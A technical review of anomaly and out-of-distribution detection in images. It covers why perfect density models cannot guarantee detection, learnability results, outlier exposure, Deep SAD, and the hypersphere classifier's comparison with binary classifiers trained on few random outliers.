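In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) used the change-of-variables formula to argue against flagging anomalies by low density. They held that, given unlimited data and a model that can represent anything, the verdict on an object should not change when it is described in other coordinates without losing information. Classification satisfies this principle, but flagging low densities does not. They proved that, for practically any ranking of the inputs, some invertible change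 of coordinates makes the exact density follow that ranking, and that changing a single coordinate is enough. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution, such as a Gaussian, unchanged.

In one of their examples, nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, and about one in a thousand is white. A person would pick out the white ones. But the black shades occupy a volume of colour space 1,000 times larger than the white ones, so both have the same density. A perfect density model instead flags one particular dark grey.

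The ratio h1/h2 does not have this problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. Suppose faulty plates are uniform in width. In terms of width, the ratio is 2x/1 = 2x. In terms of area, normal plates have density 1 and faulty ones 1/(2√u), so the ratio is 2√u = 2x. Using the ratio requires choosing a distribution for faulty plates. Le Lan and Dinh regard this as an advantage, because the assumption can then be inspected.

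### What learned features change

Most deep detectors measure density or distance in the output of a neural network, which describes an image in different coordinates, using features instead of pixels. If the network were invertible, a uniform reference over the features would correspond to a non-uniform h2 over pixels, with more anomalies expected where the network spreads images apart, so choosing the features is one way to choose h2.

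A uniform reference is much more sensible in the feature space of a network that places dogs far from cats, and all static in one small corner, than it is in pixel space. This may explain why Ding and colleagues succeeded with the likelihood of pretrained features after others had failed with pixels.

Real networks also discard information. If two images produce identical features, no rule applied to the features can tell them apart, so a detector built on a network that discards fine texture cannot find scratches. Hypersphere collapse is the extreme case, in which the network maps every image to the same features.

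Le Lan and Dinh maintain that good features alone do not guarantee that a density model will detect anomalies. Even if each feature stood for one meaningful property, stretching and squeezing the features could produce any ranking of the inputs by density. They admit that people rarely design inputs to mislead a density model, though cameras and image-processing software distort the coordinates in ways nobody chose with anomalies in mind. Their theorems therefore rule out a guarantee but do not show that ordinary features usually fail. Judging whether a given set of features suits the anomalies at hand requires knowledge about those anomalies.

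### No detector catches every kind of anomaly

The general impossibility argument takes two lines:

1. Every useful detector accepts some region of inputs, and it catches none of the anomalies if they all lie in that region.
2. Any guarantee of detection must therefore restrict h2.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a detector can fail even if it knows the distribution of normal data exactly. A detector reduces each input to a single score. Except in degenerate cases, one can rearrange the normal data in a way that changes the distribution of the inputs but not of their scores. The detector then does no better than chance at telling the rearranged data from normal data.

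One example is a round, two-dimensional bell curve, whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. If every point moves along its circle until it lies on one diagonal line, each point keeps its distance from the centre and therefore its density. A detector based on density can't distinguish the moved points from the originals, so its AUC is 50%. A detector that examined many points together would easily detect the line, but the theorem concerns detectors that score one input at a time, such as the camera over the belt.

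Detection is still possible despite this result, which Zhang and colleagues used to argue that researchers should state which anomalies they want to detect. They then considered why generative models rate images of house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 images. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) had explained this by typicality, the idea that the densest region may not be where samples usually fall. Zhang and colleagues objected that this explanation requires house numbers to be possible, though very improbable, draws from the CIFAR-10 distribution. They thought it more plausible that such draws are impossible. In that case, a perfect model would give every house number a density of zero and detect them all, so the failure must come from errors in the models.

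They also dispute that the typical set is especially suited to defining what is normal. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet the typical set excludes it because typical sequences contain about 75 heads. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence produces a set of the same size with a higher total probability.

A model can generate normal images well and still fail as an anomaly detector, because a small modelling error can make it rate anomalies as more likely than normal images. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 10,000 anomalous ones that never occur. If a model wrongly moves 1% of the probability evenly onto the anomalous images, it rates each of them as more likely than any normal image. Yet 99 out of 100 images it generates are still normal, and its average log-likelihood on normal images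 falls only from −13.82 to −13.83. With only 100 anomalous images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough.

Some experiments suggest that the training is at fault. Kirichenko and colleagues successfully trained a flow to give low likelihood to particular outside images. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and the likelihoods of normal images stayed high. The networks can represent a suitable density, but ordinary training does not produce it.

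Le Lan and Dinh question the premise that the two kinds of image never overlap, because adding any Gaussian noise to either dataset gives every possible image a positive density. Zhang and colleagues reply to the coordinate argument that no change of coordinates can move an impossible image into the possible region, but they acknowledge that nobody can test whether the overlap exists. Their account seems persuasive for house numbers, but it is weaker for defects. A faint scratch may look exactly like a reflection on a good screw, and then no density model, however accurate, could separate the two. Both groups agree that, in practice, a detector needs an explicit assumption about anomalies.

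### When is detection learnable?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) call detection learnable if some training procedure, given only normal data, approaches the best error its family of classifiers can achieve. It must do so at a guaranteed rate for every combination of normal data and anomalies under consideration. They show that if the combinations are unrestricted, detection is not learnable for any family that can divide inputs into normal and anomalous in more than one way.

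Overlap between normal and anomalous data is one reason learning can fail. Suppose a photograph could equally well show a good screw or a defective one. Accepting the photograph leads to fewer errors if nearly all screws on the belt are good, but flagging it does if most are defective. The training photographs are the same in both cases, so no procedure can learn the right answer for both.

Assuming that anomalies and normal data don't overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, because anomalies may still lie arbitrarily close to normal data. Fang and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently large standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible CIFAR-sized images, so the result gives little reassurance in practice.

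A more useful restriction is that every anomaly lies at least some fixed distance from the normal data. If the input space is also closed and bounded, a nearest-neighbour detector is consistent under mild conditions. This covers cases such as distinguishing handwritten digits from photographs of textures. Similar datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, may overlap, and the theory does not settle whether detection is learnable in that case.

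The overlap argument could be challenged because it depends on the share of anomalies, whereas AUC does not. However, Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, adapted the theory to common evaluation measures and still obtained impossibility theorems. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the requirement that one guarantee cover all cases uniformly, and several of the negative results then become positive. This suggests that the pessimism comes partly from a strict definition of learning. Relaxing the definition does not affect the two-line argument, which applies however the detector was trained. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still cites the impossibility theorems as established when the distributions are unrestricted.

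### Choosing something better than uniform

Several fixes for likelihood-based detection in effect replace the uniform h2. One divides the likelihood under a model of normal data by the likelihood under a model trained on perturbed copies of those data. Others use an image compressor or a model trained on a broad collection of web images for the denominator. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that such ratios are a principled method rather than a mere fix. The Neyman–Pearson lemma supports these ratios as long as the distribution in the denominator resembles that of the actual anomalies.

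A classifier can learn the same kind of ratio from examples, as it does with uniform noise, without modeling each density separately. With auxiliary outliers such as random web images, h2 is the distribution of photographs in general, so the classifier learns to distinguish cats from other pictures instead of from static. With altered normal samples, as in CutPaste, h2 lies close to the normal data and covers the flaws that the alteration produces.

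## How are outliers added to training?

Random photographs from the web are easy to collect, and few of them show the objects, such as screws or cats, that a given detector should accept as normal. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) proposed using such photographs as examples of outliers during training in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. In their 2020 review, Ruff and colleagues call these images auxiliary examples and rank them as more informative than artificial examples such as noise, but less informative than true anomalies that an expert has confirmed.

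### Adding a term to the objective

Outlier exposure keeps the detector's original training objective and adds a term for outliers:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(f(x), y) + λ · Eₓ′ [ L_OE(f(x′), f(x), y) ] ]

Here f is the network, x a normal sample, y its class label if it has one, and x′ an auxiliary outlier. L is the original loss, L_OE is the loss on outliers, and λ is the weight on L_OE. The form of L_OE depends on the detector.

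Most of the 2018 experiments started from a classifier trained on labelled normal data, like the screw-sorting camera. Such a classifier flags an input when its highest class probability is low. For this detector, L_OE is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output, so the loss is higher when the network is confident about an outlier. With ten classes, L_OE is at its minimum of log 10, or about 2.30, when the output is 10% for each class. It rises to 4.15 when the output is 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others.

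A density model has no classes to be unsure about, so Hendrycks and colleagues compared likelihoods instead. The loss for a pair of images is

max{0, number of pixels + nll(x) − nll(x′)}

where nll is the negative log-likelihood. It reaches zero once the outlier is less likely than the normal image by a margin of one unit per pixel. In 2019, Hendrycks and other colleagues adapted outlier exposure to their transformation-predicting detector, which needs no class labels. They trained it to spread its probability evenly over the possible transformations whenever it saw an outlier. In the results that Liznerski and colleagues compiled, this raised the detector's mean AUC on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 95.6%.

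*AOE* (2026) argues that the uniform target suppresses the differences between the network's predictions too strongly. It instead labels each outlier with a softened version of the network's own prediction.

### Where the outliers come from

Hendrycks and colleagues took image outliers from Tiny Images and the 22,000-class ImageNet, the same two sources used in the later one-vs-rest tests. They took text outliers from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They made sure the outliers did not overlap with the test anomalies, because otherwise a good score might only show that the detector had seen those anomalies before.

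This rule is easier to apply to ImageNet, where researchers can remove whole classes, than to Tiny Images. Tiny Images was scraped from the web, so it may well contain other photographs of trucks even without the CIFAR images. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) used the same sources in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* and state that their outliers include no examples of the test anomalies' classes, though this is hard to check for Tiny Images.

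Choosing λ by its results on the test anomalies would also break the rule, though less visibly. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore chose it using separate validation anomalies, made by methods such as shuffling the patches of a normal image or averaging two normal images.

MIT withdrew Tiny Images in 2020 and urged researchers to delete their copies, because the dataset contained offensive images and used derogatory terms as categories (The Next Web, 2020). Liznerski and colleagues still trained some models on it in 2022 to keep their results comparable with earlier work.

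### The results of 2018

Hendrycks and colleagues tested each detector on eight to ten kinds of anomaly, with five normal samples for every anomaly. Outlier exposure raised the average AUC on every dataset:

| Normal data | AUC without outliers | AUC with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of objects) | 64.9% | 92.2% |
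| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups (online discussions) | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC (questions) | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST (film reviews) | 61.6% | 89.3% |

Before fine-tuning with outliers, a threshold that caught 95% of the anomalies on CIFAR-10 flagged 34.9% of the normal images. After ten passes of fine-tuning, it flagged 9.5%. Training with outliers from the start lowered this to about 6% but took more computation.

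The outliers did not have to look like the test anomalies. Training the house-number detector with natural photographs as outliers raised its AUC on icons and emojis from 96.4% to 99.8%. Outlier exposure also reduced the tendency of density models to assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to normal images. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUC of PixelCNN++ on house numbers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%.

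However, the averages combine large improvements with very small ones. On artificial anomalies such as Gaussian noise, the CIFAR-100 detector's AUC rose from 64.7% to 95.7%. On CIFAR-10 images, which closely resemble CIFAR-100, it rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. The scene detector's AUC rose from 61.5% to 63.1% on scene categories missing from its training data. Outlier exposure therefore helped least when anomalies were most like normal data. The baseline in the table was also a simple one that was never trained to detect anomalies, so other methods might achieve some of the same gain.

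### What makes outliers useful

Artificial outliers did much worse than real ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues used normal images with added noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other anomalies. They also tried images from a generative adversarial network (GAN) that an earlier method had trained to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, these images raised the AUC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and fine-tuning the same network on web images raised it to 97.2%.

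The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. With ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, a CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUPR of 78.5%, compared with about 17% for random scores. Thirty classes raised it to 85.1%, and further classes added almost nothing. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million web images made a negligible difference.

Outliers can also be too easy to recognise. Suppose normal text is all in lower case and the outliers contain capital letters. The network can satisfy the outlier term by looking for capitals and learn nothing about the content. In the text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues improved detection significantly by processing the outliers to look more like the normal data. Concentrating on the hardest outliers made the detector better at detecting the most difficult anomalies but slightly worse at detecting plain noise.

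To address these weaknesses, some later methods choose outliers from the auxiliary set more carefully, and others create new ones. VOS, for instance, models each normal class in feature space and samples outliers from the regions where that class is unlikely. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which reviews these methods, warns that detectors still tend to overfit to differences between datasets, such as how the images were collected, instead of learning what the images show. Shen, Fang and colleagues observe in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) that most research still applies the outlier loss to the classifier's final outputs. Their method learns one feature subspace from normal data and another from outliers, and scores an input by how much better one subspace reconstructs it than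 the other.

### Deep SAD: pushing anomalies away from the centre

A one-class detector such as Deep SVDD, which pulls normal images towards a centre c, needs a different outlier term because it has no class probabilities. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, supplied one with a method called Deep SAD. It minimises

(1/(n+m)) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (η/(n+m)) Σⱼ (‖φ(x̃ⱼ; W) − c‖²)^ỹⱼ + weight decay

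The first sum runs over n unlabelled samples, assumed to be mostly normal. The second runs over m labelled samples, where ỹ is +1 for a normal sample and −1 for an anomaly. The exponent of −1 inverts an anomaly's squared distance, so its term in the sum is 10 at a squared distance of 0.1 and 0.25 at a squared distance of 4. The constant η weights the labelled samples, and η = 1 worked well. Without labelled samples, the objective is the same as Deep SVDD's.

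For anomalies, Ruff and colleagues used the inverse of the squared distance from the centre as the loss. This loss is smooth and never falls below zero, but it is infinite at the centre, so they added a tiny constant to the denominator. Reversing the sign of the squared distance instead made the optimisation diverge, because that loss has no lowest value and training could reduce it forever by moving an anomaly further out. A hinge loss, which stops penalising anomalies beyond a set margin, was difficult to optimise and gave worse results.

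Deep SAD requires normal samples to gather around c, but anomalies can lie anywhere far from it and don't have to resemble each other. An ordinary classifier typically relies on the cluster assumption that similar points belong to the same class. Ruff and colleagues consider this reasonable for normal data but wrong for anomalies, since two anomalies may have nothing in common. They designed Deep SAD for a small number of confirmed anomalies, but web images can replace them without changing the formula.

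### The hypersphere classifier

In their 2021 paper, Ruff and colleagues replaced the inverse distance with a term derived from the standard loss for two-class classification. Let z = φ(x) be the network's output for an image, and let l(z) be the probability that the image is normal. With y = 1 for normal images and y = 0 for outliers, the cross-entropy loss for one image is

−y log l(z) − (1 − y) log(1 − l(z))

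The choice of l determines the detector. The hypersphere classifier (HSC) uses

l(z) = exp(−‖z‖²)

which is 1 at the origin and falls towards 0 in every direction. For a normal image, −log l(z) is simply ‖z‖². For an outlier, the loss is −log(1 − exp(−‖z‖²)). After training, the squared distance from the origin serves as the anomaly score.

Suppose the network places an outlier at a squared distance of 0.1. Then exp(−0.1) is about 0.905, which means the network considers the outlier 90.5% likely to be normal, and the loss is −log(0.095), or about 2.35. At a squared distance of 4, the probability is only 1.8% and the loss about 0.02. The next table gives these costs beside those of Deep SAD with c = 0 and η = 1:

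| Squared distance from centre | Cost of a normal image (both methods) | Cost of an outlier, HSC | Cost of an outlier, Deep SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.35 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

A single outlier near the centre can dominate the Deep SAD loss. The HSC loss grows only logarithmically as an outlier approaches the centre, which may be one reason HSC detected anomalies better in Ruff and colleagues' experiments.

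They also tried other measures of distance. The best was the pseudo-Huber function, √(‖z‖² + 1) − 1, which behaves like a squared distance near the centre and like an ordinary distance far from it. A stray normal image at a squared distance of 100 adds about 9 to the loss instead of 100, so it has much less influence on the rest of the network.

### Why outliers prevent collapse

If the training set contains no outliers, the HSC loss is the average of ‖φ(x)‖² over the normal images. Apart from weight decay, this is the Deep SVDD objective with its centre at zero, so a network whose weights are all zero would minimise it.

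With outliers in the training set, such a network has an infinite loss. It could still collapse to a different point, but this is costly too. Suppose half of each training batch consists of outliers, as in the experiments of Ruff and colleagues, and the network places every image at the same squared distance r. The average loss per image is

½ [ r − log(1 − e⁻ʳ) ]

The minimum is at r = log 2, where the loss is also log 2, or about 0.69. Assigning equal probability to "normal" and "outlier" gives the same loss, and any network that separates the two groups even slightly can do better. HSC therefore needs no constraints on the centre or the layers to rule out collapse. The noise-injection method in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* also uses a cross-entropy loss to prevent collapse.

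Avoiding collapse guarantees only that the network can distinguish normal images from the training outliers. If the training outliers are capital letters, for example, the network may have learned only to spot capital letters.

### Half-spaces and spheres

The binary classifier (BCE) uses the same cross-entropy loss and can use the same network φ. Only the last step differs:

l(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·z + b)))

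This is a linear layer with weights w and bias b, followed by a sigmoid. The classifier labels an image normal when l(z) ≥ ½, or equivalently when w·z + b ≥ 0. Its normal region in feature space is therefore a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. HSC labels an image normal when ‖z‖² ≤ log 2, so its normal region is a ball around the origin.

Suppose each input is a single number and the network leaves it unchanged. Normal inputs lie near 0 and the training outliers near 3. BCE will put its boundary between them, perhaps at 1.5, and accept everything below it. An input of −100 then counts as very normal, although the training data contained nothing like it. HSC accepts only inputs between about −0.83 and 0.83, so it rejects −100. *Single-Model Attribution of Generative Models Through Final-Layer Inversion* (2023) likewise distinguishes anomaly detectors, which aim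 for a bounded accepted region, from logistic regression, whose accepted region is unbounded.

In a deep detector, the important region is the preimage, the set of all inputs that the network sends into the half-space or the ball. Ruff and colleagues note that the preimage of a half-space need not be compact (closed and bounded). They introduced the ball to "enforce" a compact preimage, but Liznerski and colleagues later wrote "encourage", which is more accurate. If the network in the example first replaces every negative number with 0, as a common activation function does, then −100 lands exactly on the centre. HSC accepts it, and the problem does not show up in the training loss.

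The practical danger is that the accepted region includes large areas far from any normal image. The region cannot be unbounded, because pixel values have upper and lower limits.

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, HSC and BCE would rank images identically. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when l equals the true probability that an image is normal. If half the training images are outliers, that probability is

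h1(x) / (h1(x) + h2(x))

where h2 is now the density of the auxiliary outliers. The HSC score then becomes log(1 + h2/h1), and the quantity w·z + b in BCE becomes log(h1/h2). Both depend only on the density ratio from the previous section, so the two detectors would have the same AUC. Any difference between them must come from limited data and imperfect training. It should be largest where training provided neither normal images nor outliers, because the loss does not constrain the network there.

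### The classical prediction

Liznerski and colleagues illustrate the usual view with a two-dimensional toy problem. They trained a BCE network and an HSC network on the same normal points, first with outliers that fully represented the anomalies and then with a skewed set. With representative outliers, both networks learned a normal region that also excluded new anomalies. With skewed outliers, HSC still enclosed the normal points tightly, but the BCE region extended into areas where new anomalies could fall.

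Outliers are skewed when they are clustered or too few to cover the input space. In high dimensions they are almost always too few, as with uniform noise. The classical prediction is therefore that an ordinary classifier trained with random images as outliers should fail on unseen kinds of anomaly, and a detector that accepts only a compact region of inputs should do better.

Before outlier exposure was introduced, *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2014) argued that detectors derived from supervised learning are likely to miss new classes of anomaly, just as security software that recognises the signatures of known attacks misses new ones. It recommended starting from a description of the normal data and using known anomalies to refine it, an approach that Deep SAD later followed.

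Liznerski and colleagues call the intuition "deceptively reasonable", because it held in two dimensions but mostly failed in their experiments on natural photographs.

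## How much do a few random images help, and when do they fail?

If the classical prediction is right, HSC should catch more new kinds of anomaly than BCE when both train with random photographs as outliers. Ruff and colleagues tested this in a 2021 paper, and all of them worked with Liznerski to extend the experiments in 2022. In the main experiments, they trained every network from scratch, so the outliers were the only outside images that could influence a detector.

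### Training with the full outlier pool

HSC and BCE both used a small network with three convolutional layers for CIFAR-10 and a larger residual network for ImageNet-30. Each training batch contained 128 normal images and 128 outliers, all with random crops, flips, colour changes and pixel noise. On CIFAR-10, training passed through the 5,000 normal images 200 times, so each detector processed about a million outliers.

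Liznerski and colleagues added further one-vs-rest tests. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, and DTD contains 47 kinds of texture, such as "cracked" and "braided". Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For the birds and textures, the outliers came from the 22,000-class ImageNet. For Fashion-MNIST they were greyscale CIFAR-100 images, and for MNIST they were handwritten characters from a related dataset, EMNIST. The mean AUCs were:

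| Normal data | Deep SVDD (no outliers) | CSI (no outliers) | HSC | BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8% | 94.3% | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet-30 | 61.1% | 91.6% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| CUB (birds) | 59.0% | – | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 56.8% | – | 72.7% | 73.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | – | 87.3% | 86.4% |
| MNIST | 95.8% | – | 98.2% | 98.4% |

(For Deep SVDD on MNIST, the paper's summary gives 97.6%, but its ten per-class results average 95.8%.)

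The ordinary classifier (BCE) did best on both main benchmarks, contrary to the classical prediction, but its lead over HSC was tiny. On CIFAR-10, it was ahead in seven of the ten classes, never by more than half a point. Training with outliers mattered far more than the choice between the two losses.

The random alterations explain some of the rise from 64.8% to 96.1% on CIFAR-10. In a separate comparison, HSC reached 96.1% with them and 91.8% without. A bigger network cannot explain the rise, because Deep SVDD also had three convolutional layers. Without any outside images, CSI came within two points of BCE on CIFAR-10 and beat it on automobiles and horses, but CSI used a larger network.

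An earlier experiment had seemed to confirm the classical view. In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier with the focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that gives more weight to hard examples. It reached 87.3% on CIFAR-10 and only 56.1% on ImageNet-30. When Ruff and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the same data, they obtained 95.8% and 97.5%. They suspect that the earlier batches did not contain equal numbers of normal images and outliers, but they could not check because the code was not public.

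### How few outliers are enough?

Ruff and colleagues varied the number of outliers, starting from a single image. When they had fewer than 128, they repeated images within a batch, and the random alterations made each copy slightly different.

Liznerski and colleagues found that BCE trained with 64 random photographs as outliers beat the 85.7% that had been the record on ImageNet-30, as far as they knew. A transformation-predicting detector trained with tens of thousands of outliers had set that record. BCE needed about 256 outliers to pass CSI's 91.6%. On CIFAR-10, 128 outliers were enough to make BCE competitive with methods that use none.

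These numbers are surprisingly small, since 128 points of uniform noise would leave nearly all of the boundary unconstrained.

HSC did better than BCE when outliers were very scarce, but BCE overtook it at 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on ImageNet-30 and CUB. The classical view therefore holds on photographs too, but only for these small numbers of outliers. Liznerski and colleagues attribute HSC's advantage to the part of its loss that gathers normal images around a centre, which helps even when the outliers carry little information.

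That range still matters in practice, because some kinds of data lack large and varied outlier sets. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) give the example in *AP-OOD* of recordings of industrial machines, where defects are too rare to supply many outliers. Their detector works on text, and they trained it with the same loss as HSC so that it could use however many outliers were available.

### The best and worst single outlier

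To find out how much depends on which outliers are chosen, Liznerski and colleagues reduced the outlier set to one image and searched for the image that gave the highest or lowest AUC. Trying every image was impossible, so they used an evolutionary algorithm:

1. Pick 64 random images from the pool. For each one, train a detector on all the normal images plus that single outlier, and measure its AUC on the test set.
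2. Build a new set of 64 by repeatedly drawing three images at random and keeping the best of the three.
3. Replace about half of these with similar images from the pool, and occasionally replace a pair with images that resemble both.
4. Train and test again, and repeat for 50 rounds.

With two training runs for every candidate, one search took about 6,500 runs. The researchers ran separate searches for each normal class, using all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and the first ten of ImageNet-30:

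| Single outlier | HSC, CIFAR-10 | BCE, CIFAR-10 | HSC, ten ImageNet classes | BCE, ten ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best found | 77.7% | 69.9% | 79.3% | 75.5% |
| Worst found | 43.3% | 31.6% | 39.2% | 26.3% |

Deep SVDD, which uses no outliers, averages 59.7% on the same ten ImageNet classes, so one good outlier can add almost 20 points, for an average of 79.3%. But the search used the test anomalies to choose that outlier, which nobody could do in practice, so anyone picking an image at random should expect a smaller gain. Liznerski and colleagues estimate that the best single outlier helps HSC about as much as 32 random ones.

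HSC's lead at the top of the table is also less certain than it looks, because plain random search found better single outliers for BCE on the ImageNet classes, giving it an average of 77.8% against 79.5% for HSC. The difference is much clearer at the bottom. Changing one training image lowered BCE's AUC from 84.8% to 13.6% when dragonflies were the normal class.

A simplified model by Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *RODEO*, helps to explain how an AUC can fall so far below chance. Normal data form a round cluster at the origin, the training outliers form another cluster, and the test anomalies form a third. The best classifier for the training data puts a flat boundary halfway between the first two clusters, so its score measures only how far an input lies in the direction of the outliers. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 1, the AUC works out as

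AUC = Φ(d cos θ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, d is the distance of the anomalies from the origin, and θ is the angle between the direction of the anomalies and that of the outliers. With d = 3, the AUC is 98% if both lie in the same direction, 86% at 60 degrees, 50% at a right angle and 2% if they lie on opposite sides. A single bad outlier can therefore be much worse than none.

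Placing training outliers on every side of the normal data solves the problem in this model. Mirzaei and colleagues proved that if the clusters are very tight and the training outliers come from all directions at the same distance as the anomalies, the best classifier accepts a ball around the normal data and makes no errors. With such outliers, a binary classifier with a flexible network could learn this closed region without a loss designed to produce one. Their proof requires infinitely many outlier clusters, so it does not explain why 64 photographs are enough.

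With ships as the normal class, the best outliers the search found for HSC were all brownish outdoor photographs. The best for BCE had little in common and included greenery, stylised text and a picture that was mostly sky. The worst outliers often had similar colours to the normal images. This seems to conflict with earlier findings that outliers close to the normal data are the most useful, and Liznerski and colleagues suggest those findings may not hold when there are few outliers.

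### Training against beavers

In another experiment, Ruff and colleagues kept the outliers plentiful but limited their variety, drawing them for CIFAR-10 from a chosen number of CIFAR-100 classes. More classes gave a higher AUC, as expected, but even one class worked well. A classifier trained only to tell automobiles from beavers was a competitive automobile detector, although the test anomalies included no beavers.

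A single CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, and with that many, BCE already outperformed HSC. Liznerski and colleagues conclude that variety matters less than one might expect. The 2018 outlier exposure experiments had suggested the opposite, but their normal data consisted of ten labelled classes, whereas the detector here had to recognise only automobiles.

The beaver result is also less mysterious than it first appears. Six of the nine anomaly classes in that test are animals, and the other three are airplanes, ships and trucks. Suppose the classifier learned only to tell vehicles from animals. It would separate automobiles perfectly from the six animal classes and would do no better than chance on the three vehicle classes. Its AUC would be

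(6 × 100% + 3 × 50%) / 9 ≈ 83%

This is higher than any method's best result with a single outlier, and achieving it doesn't require what most people would call recognising an automobile. Such a detector would be of little use for picking out trucks.

### The multiscale hypothesis

Ruff and colleagues think a few photographs help so much because each one contains information at several spatial scales. Suppose the normal class is cats and one outlier is a photograph of a beach. The photograph is blue above and yellow below at the largest scale, has a straight horizon at a medium scale, and shows the grain of the sand at the smallest. Each feature is an example of something that is not a cat, so 64 photographs may provide hundreds of examples.

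One experiment tested the idea by blurring 64 outliers for ImageNet-30 with a Gaussian filter, which removes fine detail first and coarser detail as the blur increases. The AUC fell quickly, even with slight blurring, and with enough blur HSC did better than BCE. On CIFAR-10, with 128 outliers, the AUC fell in much the same way. On handwritten digits, which have almost no structure at different scales, HSC continued to perform well and beat BCE at every level of blur.

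The results fit the hypothesis, but they also have a simpler explanation. The researchers blurred only the outliers, so the normal images and the test anomalies stayed sharp. A network can then achieve a low training loss by treating sharp images as normal and blurred ones as outliers. It would then accept the test anomalies, and the AUC would fall even if fine detail contained no useful information about anomalies.

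A later experiment by Liznerski and colleagues avoids this problem by filtering every image, including the normal ones and the test anomalies, before repeating the search for the best single outlier. On CIFAR-10, the low-pass filter kept only 16 of the 1,024 frequency components in each colour channel, leaving little more than a few blurry patches of colour. HSC's best AUC barely changed, from 77.7% to 77.5%, and BCE's fell only from 69.9% to 68.5%. HSC's AUC dropped further, to 68.8%, when they instead removed the coarse structure and kept the fine detail.

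On CIFAR-10, broad patterns of colour account for nearly all the benefit of one well-chosen outlier. On the ImageNet classes, the best AUCs were between 73% and 78% with either kind of filtering, so coarse or fine structure alone was enough to get most of the benefit. These results weaken the claim that outliers are informative because they combine many scales, but they don't refute it. An AUC of 78% from one selected image is far from the results with 64 or 128 random images, where fine detail may matter more.

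### What did the outlier pools contain?

The results would be much less impressive if the "random" outliers included the test anomalies. Ruff and colleagues state that the outliers did not include them, but this is doubtful for CIFAR-10.

Following Hendrycks and colleagues, they removed only the CIFAR photographs from Tiny Images and left other images of the same classes in place. CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, so the remaining pool almost certainly contains many more cats, trucks and ships, including examples of whichever class is normal. Training labels these examples as outliers, which can only make the detector's task harder.

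The pool for ImageNet-30 is cleaner because researchers removed whole classes from it. (Liznerski and colleagues mention removing only the 30 test classes in one caption, but all 1,000 standard classes in their description of the experiment.) Close relatives of the removed classes remain, though, because ImageNet arranges its classes in a hierarchy of word meanings. The pool has no "airliner" class, but it has other aircraft, and a photograph filed under a broader term could easily show an airliner.

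For the birds and textures, Liznerski and colleagues do not mention removing anything, although ImageNet has many bird classes. If overlap alone produced high scores, the bird detectors should have done well, but BCE reached only 84.1%. This is weak evidence against the objection, because telling bird species apart is a harder task and each detector had only 30 normal images to train on.

The experiments with few outliers better address the concern that the pool contains images of the anomaly classes. Suppose that each CIFAR-10 class makes up one in a thousand images in the pool. A million outliers would then include about 9,000 images of the nine anomaly classes, which is plenty to learn from, but 128 outliers would include only about one. One such image probably could not make BCE competitive with the best methods that use no outliers.

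The more serious version of the objection is that the outlier set contains classes similar to the test anomalies, even if it contains none of the same classes. A network that learns to reject tractors also learns a good deal about trucks. Using a small outlier set does not prevent this, because most web photographs show animals, vehicles, people, buildings and household objects, and so do the test anomalies. In terms of the density ratio, the outlier distribution h2 is therefore close to the distribution of the test anomalies.

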